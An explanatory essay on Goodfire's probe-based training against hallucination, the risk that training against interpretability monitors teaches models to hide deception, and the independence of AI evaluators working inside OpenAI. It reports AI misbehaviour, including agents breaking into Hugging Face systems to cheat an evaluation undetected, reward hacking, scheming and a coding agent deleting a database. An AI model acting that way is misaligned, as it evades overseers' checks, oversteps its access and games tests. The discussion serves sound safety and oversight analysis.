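The researchers had Gemma answer a set of prompts, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the checkable claims in the answers. They used these to train one probe to find such claims. Gemini then searched the web and marked each claim as supported or hallucinated, and the researchers trained a second probe to predict those marks. The probes could then find and classify claims in new text without a web search.

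The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a copy of Gemma to repair its own claims when the probes flagged them as doubtful. They ran each attempted repair through the original Gemma, which they kept frozen, and based the reward on the probes' readings of that frozen model.

Goodfire reports that this cut hallucinations by half compared with the same model before training, so a model that had made 20 false claims in every hundred would still make about 10. Goodfire also published a viewer for comparing the two models' answers to selected questions from LongFact++, a test of long factual answers. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary of the paper, adds that the training had no unwanted side effects and that the probe still worked as a monitor afterwards.

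### Whether training ruins the check

Suppose a developer trains a model with a penalty that applies whenever a probe detects deception. The model can avoid the penalty by not deceiving anyone or by deceiving in a way the probe can't detect. If hidden deception is easier to learn, the developer ends up with a deceptive model and a probe that doesn't fire. People on LessWrong call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique" because it can ruin the tool that would have revealed the problem.

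McGrath accepts that simple versions fail in this way and points to the frozen copy as one solution. The reward doesn't depend on the trained model's own activations, so the model can increase it only by changing its words, not by disguising those activations. McGrath writes that the method kept working over billions of tokens (word fragments) of training, and that the probe, surprisingly, could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own activations.

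This is good evidence that training on interpretability doesn't always ruin the probe. But using a frozen copy makes the experiment similar to the ordinary practice of rewarding a model based on a separate network's score of its output. The trained model could still learn wording that fools the frozen copy. Hallucination is also an easy test because Gemini could label the claims by looking them up on the web, which wouldn't work for checking whether a model is hiding its aims.

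*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026), from outside Goodfire, gives an example of a reward that failed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it. The researchers used features from a model that controls a simulated robot to score the robot's possible actions. Picking high-scoring actions raised the score well above that of randomly chosen ones, but the robot didn't succeed more often. They did no training, so this doesn't show a model learning to hide anything, but it does show that a feature can correlate with success without being a good target to optimize.

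McGrath's broader answer is to use one set of interpretability tools in training and a different set for testing. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly. A developer needs to test a finished model thoroughly only once, so it can use slower methods that take more compute, such as AI agents that investigate the model for a long time. He concedes that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent the two sets can be. A model that learned to evade one tool might also evade other tools that rely on that assumption. He calls all such solutions hypothetical and writes that they would need extensive testing before anyone used them in a frontier training run.

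One LessWrong commenter thought that choosing among features would help only if researchers could correctly interpret all of them, because otherwise the pressure would move into the parts they don't understand. Another compared Goodfire's essay to a really clever design for a perpetual motion machine. Both objections are strongest for a fault that the training data keep reinforcing, since training can then produce the fault by another route. They are weaker for an accidental habit like the pirate talk, which the data may do little to bring back once the developer has found a clean way to leave it out.

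A third commenter had no opinion on Goodfire but defended the general idea by comparing it with compassion. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to something in its model of the world, and compassion doesn't usually fade with age. This suggests that a stable design is possible but not how to build one, and the commenter thought the theory needed was quite different from what Goodfire was working on.

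### The argument with Habryka

In the same month, Oliver Habryka argued with McGrath on LessWrong about where the business was heading. Habryka thought it mildly important that a company now existed to measure misalignment using interpretability and then train against the measurement. He guessed that this would make interpretability harder overall.

McGrath replied that he would endorse such methods in a frontier training run only with a strong solution for separating training from testing. He also committed Goodfire to not working on self-improving superintelligence. Habryka welcomed this but asked how it could be compatible with serving the leading labs, which had openly said they meant to build self-improving superintelligence within two or three years. He suggested that these labs would be among Goodfire's main customers.

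McGrath thought this "highly unlikely", because labs would be terrible customers. There were few of them and each would want exclusive use, so a deal would have to be enormous to be worthwhile. At that price, a lab would have a strong incentive to copy the technique, and its own staff already did similar work. Goodfire could also hardly help a lab rebuild its training system without revealing how the technique worked.

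Habryka asked McGrath why he didn't promise never to sell to the labs. McGrath answered that Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools, which he considered almost certainly harmless, or methods with a small effect on capabilities, such as ways to reduce hallucinations. He also pointed out that a very good alignment technique is worthless unless somebody uses it when it matters. He admitted that he hadn't worked out how that would happen.

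McGrath's two answers are in tension. He has good commercial reasons for avoiding the labs, but Goodfire's method can prevent a catastrophe only if the labs adopt it. Habryka thought the labs would most likely get the method by buying Goodfire, after a period of using its products or working with it. He said he was confused about how else the investors expected to make money, since the money seemed to be in frontier training.

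Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, had commented on a draft of McGrath's essay. He thought that training on interpretability was one of several directions at Goodfire and not crucial to its profits. McGrath confirmed this. Habryka was unconvinced, citing the company's marketing and what people who had worked with Goodfire had told him. Nanda replied that none of the work he had seen Goodfire do for a real customer involved such training.

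Habryka also distrusted Goodfire because, he said, it had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, and had kept some of them secret. McGrath called the concern fair, declined to go into detail and said the agreements were no longer part of the default paperwork. Such agreements matter more at Goodfire than they would at most software companies, because outsiders who want to know whether its probes still work after training depend heavily on what its researchers feel free to say.

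### OpenAI makes an approach

Goodfire's research later in 2026 mostly supports Nanda. In September the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its models' training data, described how Goodfire had used that data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and to test fixes. The same month, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presented probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating. Goodfire offered the probes as monitors. The article opens with an incident from July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to find out how to cheat on an evaluation without getting caught.

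OpenAI therefore had an urgent use for this kind of work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while staff tried to understand why OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches, and that OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Goodfire.

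Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). On 16 November, the day the talks became public, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would study its models from within. Goodfire's researchers will use their company's platform to examine the models, mainly for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, but Goodfire will also publish some of them.

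So within nine months a leading lab had become a major partner, which McGrath had thought unlikely. His reasoning has held up better than his forecast. He had said that a lab would want exclusivity and that the deal would have to be enormous, and consistent with this, OpenAI considered buying the whole company. He had also said Goodfire might provide monitoring to a lab, and monitoring is listed first in the description of Goodfire's new work. Habryka was right that a lab would try to buy Goodfire, but so far he has been wrong about the outcome.

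OpenAI does not describe using Goodfire's measurements as rewards, so McGrath may well have kept to his condition about frontier training. But a milder version of the same problem arises if OpenAI's researchers keep changing the training until Goodfire's tools stop finding faults. They would then be selecting for models that pass those tools' checks, even if no algorithm uses the readings. They could reduce this risk by holding some tools back until the end, as McGrath proposed.

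On a favourable reading, Goodfire did what safety startups are meant to do. Investors paid for research that few donors could have funded on this scale, Goodfire improved its tools on scientific models, and a frontier lab asked for help when its systems misbehaved. Hobbhahn had feared that a safety company would drift away from the most dangerous models towards easier customers, but Goodfire moved the other way.

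The arrangement could also be the start of commercial capture, where a safety organisation depends on a customer or buyer so much that it changes what it studies, says or sells. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, although he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help. Goodfire will assess a company that recently wanted to buy it and might try again. It will also use its own product for the assessment, which gives it a commercial reason to please the researchers who might keep using that product. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, owns part of Goodfire, which complicates matters further.

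Goodfire's refusal to sell is evidence against the simplest version of this story. A price of $5 billion would have given the investors from February about four times their money in nine months. But Goodfire's leaders may have expected a higher price later, and a company can depend on a customer without being owned by it. The favourable reading would be much stronger if Goodfire published a finding that embarrassed OpenAI, and much weaker if OpenAI came to supply most of Goodfire's revenue and the published findings were all about how well the tools work.

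## Should the organisations that test AI models be companies?

Apollo Research, METR and Transluce are assessors for OpenAI alongside Goodfire. All three run evaluations, which test what an AI model can do or tends to do. Apollo is a company while METR and Transluce are nonprofits, so OpenAI's scheme is a rare chance to compare both kinds of organisation doing similar work for the same developer.

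A lab can judge for itself whether an interpretability tool works, but the public can't repeat an evaluation of an unreleased model, so people have to trust whoever ran it. They have less reason to trust an evaluator that depends on the developer, and the developer decides what the evaluator sees and may also pay for the evaluation.

Accounting has the same problem, because companies pay the auditors who check their books. The law makes it less severe by requiring listed companies to have an audit, so a company can replace a strict auditor but can't go unaudited. US law also stops auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. AI developers have had much more freedom. Mowshowitz points out that nobody forced OpenAI to let these assessors in. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) borrows from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries,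 but Apollo can't make a developer follow its principles.

### Payment and permission

A year before the embedded scheme began, OpenAI described its usual terms for outside assessors in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It said that it offers to pay all of them, in money or in free use of its models, that some decline on principle, and that payment never depends on the results.

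That last rule prevents the crudest kind of influence. But an evaluator that hopes to test the next model still has a reason to go easy on this one. Refusing payment only partly helps, since a nonprofit known for its early access to new models also wants to be invited back.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published with these terms allow an assessor to use its results in research, but require OpenAI's written approval before the assessor publishes them. OpenAI's confidential information includes the outputs of any model still unreleased on the planned publication date. The research use must also be non-commercial, so a company that hoped to build its test results into a product, which is one of the main attractions of being a company, would need different terms.

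### Apollo's move to a company

Apollo studies scheming, in which an AI covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they didn't intend. It began under fiscal sponsorship, meaning it operated under an established organisation's legal status, and later became a public benefit corporation.

Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had weighed the two forms well before that, and was wary of companies. He imagined one that sells a product only to pay for its safety research. When the two compete for staff, the product tends to get them, because the company might not survive without it. The pull of investors and growth towards profit is also much more tangible than the pull towards safety. The company can defend each step towards profit as a way to have more resources for safety later, but it also gains investors who came for the product and employees who only want to ship it, which makes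 it hard to turn back. He thought profitable safety work was possible but difficult, and advised founders to take money only from people who fully supported their mission.

He is more optimistic in the personal essay that Apollo Research published alongside its change of legal form. He thinks the incentives shifted in late 2024, when researchers began to see "baby versions" of failures that theorists had predicted, such as models that cheat on their training or scheme in tests. Ordinary customers started to run into some of these too, as when a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a database. If customers and safety researchers worry about similar failures, a company can sell to the customers and learn something useful about safety.

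Hobbhahn calls such goods "AGI safety products". He defines AGI as AI that can carry out research projects that would take a human expert six months or longer. He says a product must speed up safety work more than other AI work, there must be a clear reason to expect it to help with AGI, and improving it for customers must also improve safety at the frontier. Access controls are a good example because the controls that stop a malicious employee could also restrain a misaligned AI.

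Hobbhahn's argument depends almost entirely on lessons from today's products carrying over to future systems, as he acknowledges. He writes that people who think progress in safety mostly requires theoretical breakthroughs shouldn't be convinced by it. He would leave theory and most governance work to nonprofits, along with research that could pay for itself but never grow enough to interest investors.

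His argument for becoming a company also depends on how much money safety work could use. He expected that by 2026 or 2027 an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety work, such as AI systems that design and run evaluations. He guesses that venture capital would supply this money faster than donors.

Many of the dangers he lists apply to Apollo's own field. A company that sells safety evaluations to labs may find that the labs will pay more for capability evaluations and environments for training their models. He worries about his own motivated reasoning here. One proposal is for funders to support a team for six months before it chooses a legal form, and then convert the money into shares or a donation.

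A commenter on the essay was much less worried. He argued that many successful startups change direction at least once, so safety founders should first build whatever sells and return to safety work a year later with more capital and a bigger team. This is close to the plan Hobbhahn had originally warned against, and it resembles Conjecture's first plan, which never produced the expected profits.

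Hobbhahn's case is strongest for monitoring software, which he considers the most obvious safety product, though he says its promise "has not yet been verified in practice". It is weaker for evaluations meant to inform the public. A lab that buys a testing tool wants it to find real faults so that it can fix them in private, but it may prefer a public report that finds few. Hobbhahn mentions "purer incentives" as an advantage of independent organisations over the labs' own safety teams, but independent organisations lose some of that advantage if they need the labs' business.

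### Apollo's customers and its record

Apollo now sells monitoring for AI coding agents, and its website promotes a product called Watcher. It can therefore earn money from software customers as well as from any developers that pay for tests. It has also raised money from investors, including Juniper's second fund. Having several sources of funding makes it easier for Apollo to risk offending one of them.

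Watcher creates another conflict of interest. Its potential customers often use coding agents made by the developers whose models Apollo tests. Evidence that these models scheme helps Apollo sell software that catches scheming, so its commercial interests could lead it to overstate risks as well as understate them.

Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 entries from system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. Twelve concern OpenAI's models, three Anthropic's and one Meta's. Apollo therefore relies heavily on OpenAI for access, regardless of what, if anything, OpenAI pays it.

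Apollo's findings are blunter than one would expect from an evaluator captured by the companies whose models it tests. It found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. It also found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of recognising that it was being tested, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex outperformed humans in tests of the ability to sabotage AI research. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, although a firm anxious to please could have offered vague approval.

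Apollo's more recent conclusions about OpenAI's models are mostly reassuring. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models it used for comparison. This may well be accurate, but outsiders can do little to check it. A less flattering joint project with OpenAI, published in July 2026, found that the kind of reinforcement learning OpenAI uses in production makes models more prone to do whatever appears likely to earn a reward.

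### METR and Transluce

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is not taking payment for its work inside OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and temporary workspace. Transluce has a written independence policy and will report its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Nonprofits can also make and distribute software. Transluce makes Docent, a tool for analysing how AI agents behave, which Hobbhahn praises and says a company could equally have built.

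METR is a nonprofit best known for measuring the length of tasks AI agents can complete. In its early years it didn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though it used free model access and computing credits from them.

In February and March 2026, METR persuaded four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to take part in the same exercise. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside these companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR stated that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise.

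A company with close ties to one lab would probably find such an exercise harder to arrange, because the other labs would be showing their secrets to a rival's business partner. Such ties don't always prevent access, as OpenAI let Goodfire in even though Anthropic owns part of Goodfire. But METR has no shareholders, so it could approach all four labs without raising this concern.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

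Evaluators used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late because a dangerous model might act inside the company long before the public can use it. Apollo also argues that the risk depends partly on how the company monitors its models, and that testing only the final version couldn't have caught the problem behind OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It calls for outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

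Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" on 12 September 2026, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. The programme OpenAI announced in November is narrower.

| Assessor | Legal form | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Public benefit corporation | Whether models subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
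| Goodfire | Public benefit corporation | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some published |
| METR | Nonprofit | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment; one public report |

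These differences depend more on what each organisation assesses than on whether it is a company. Apollo's team has much more time than Transluce's, but Transluce calls its pilot a first step and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. Goodfire is the exception because its main audience is OpenAI's staff, but Apollo is also a company and its reports are for the public.

OpenAI's most important powers also apply to nonprofits such as Transluce. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest, security and confidentiality before approving them to take part, and it decides whether to grant their requests for extra access. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can reveal which requests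 OpenAI refused, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

Apollo's terms are similar. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. That is a useful safeguard, although readers would know only that a finding was missing, not what it was.

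OpenAI says the programme also has common protocols on conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and the timing of publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers often give software companies time to do this too, but it means the public may hear about a fault only after the developer has dealt with it.

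### Complaints about access

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the scopes of the assessments were very narrow and that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation. Von Arx said employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and a worried employee may not want the company to know about the conversation.

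Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, and was one of three safety employees whom OpenAI later fired. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". This point bears most directly on companies, because an auditor needs to be able to notice when it has been given the wrong question, rather than just answer it as a contractor would.

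OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz liked the choice of assessors and was glad the work was happening at all, but concluded that the scheme didn't meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI presented the scheme as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

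The assessors have been critical too. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might not be able to reach a definite result.

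Apollo's complaint is some of the best evidence that a for-profit evaluator can stand up to a developer. It criticised OpenAI publicly less than three weeks after announcing the pilot, when most of the work was still to be done and it risked losing future access. It may also have had a commercial reason to complain, since an evaluator's reputation suffers if people associate it with weak assessments, but in that case its business interests supported its independence. A harder test will come if Apollo finds something seriously wrong with a model and OpenAI wants to remove the evidence.

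### Promptfoo and the risk of a sale

An evaluator that has resisted pressure from its customers for years can still lose its independence if it is sold. In 2026 OpenAI bought Promptfoo, which made open-source software for testing AI applications built on many developers' models. A business using Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's would now be relying on a tool that OpenAI owns.

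The damage is limited in this case because the software is open source. Anyone can maintain a separate copy or read the published code to see whether the tests favour OpenAI. Customers also run the tests themselves and can look at the results.

An organisation that issues judgements would be harder to replace. If OpenAI bought Apollo, few people would trust Apollo's next report on Claude, even if the same researchers ran the same tests. Anthropic would also have good reason to stop sharing unreleased models with Apollo. Becoming a public benefit corporation doesn't rule out a sale, because the directors can still agree to one. A company could give trusted people a veto over any sale to an AI developer, but investors would then have fewer ways to get their money back. A nonprofit has no shares for a lab to buy, although the lab can still hire its staff.

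### Whether testing mainly helps developers

All this assumes that a truly independent evaluator would make AI safer. The 2026 post *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* disputes that, arguing that such testing serves the developers no matter who does it. On this view, turning Apollo into a charity would change very little.

OpenAI's own account gives the objection some support. The company says it invites outside experts partly to "foster trust" in its evaluations and safeguards, and it publishes summaries of their findings with its new models. Transluce's terms let it criticise OpenAI's tests but give it no power to delay a release. A developer can therefore gain credibility from an assessment without changing much of what it does.

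But evaluators sometimes change what developers do. While preparing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the model could become if somebody deliberately trained it for harm. Outside reviewers pointed out gaps in the method, and OpenAI changed its final procedure. This is a modest example, and OpenAI chose it, so it can't show how the company responds to advice that would be expensive to follow.

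METR's work on Anthropic is a better counterexample. In November 2026 it published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up development of new models. NPR reports that the findings raised concern about how close the leading companies were to AI that builds its own successors, and that some people responded by calling for new regulation. A developer would be unlikely to want that response from a test designed to reassure the public.
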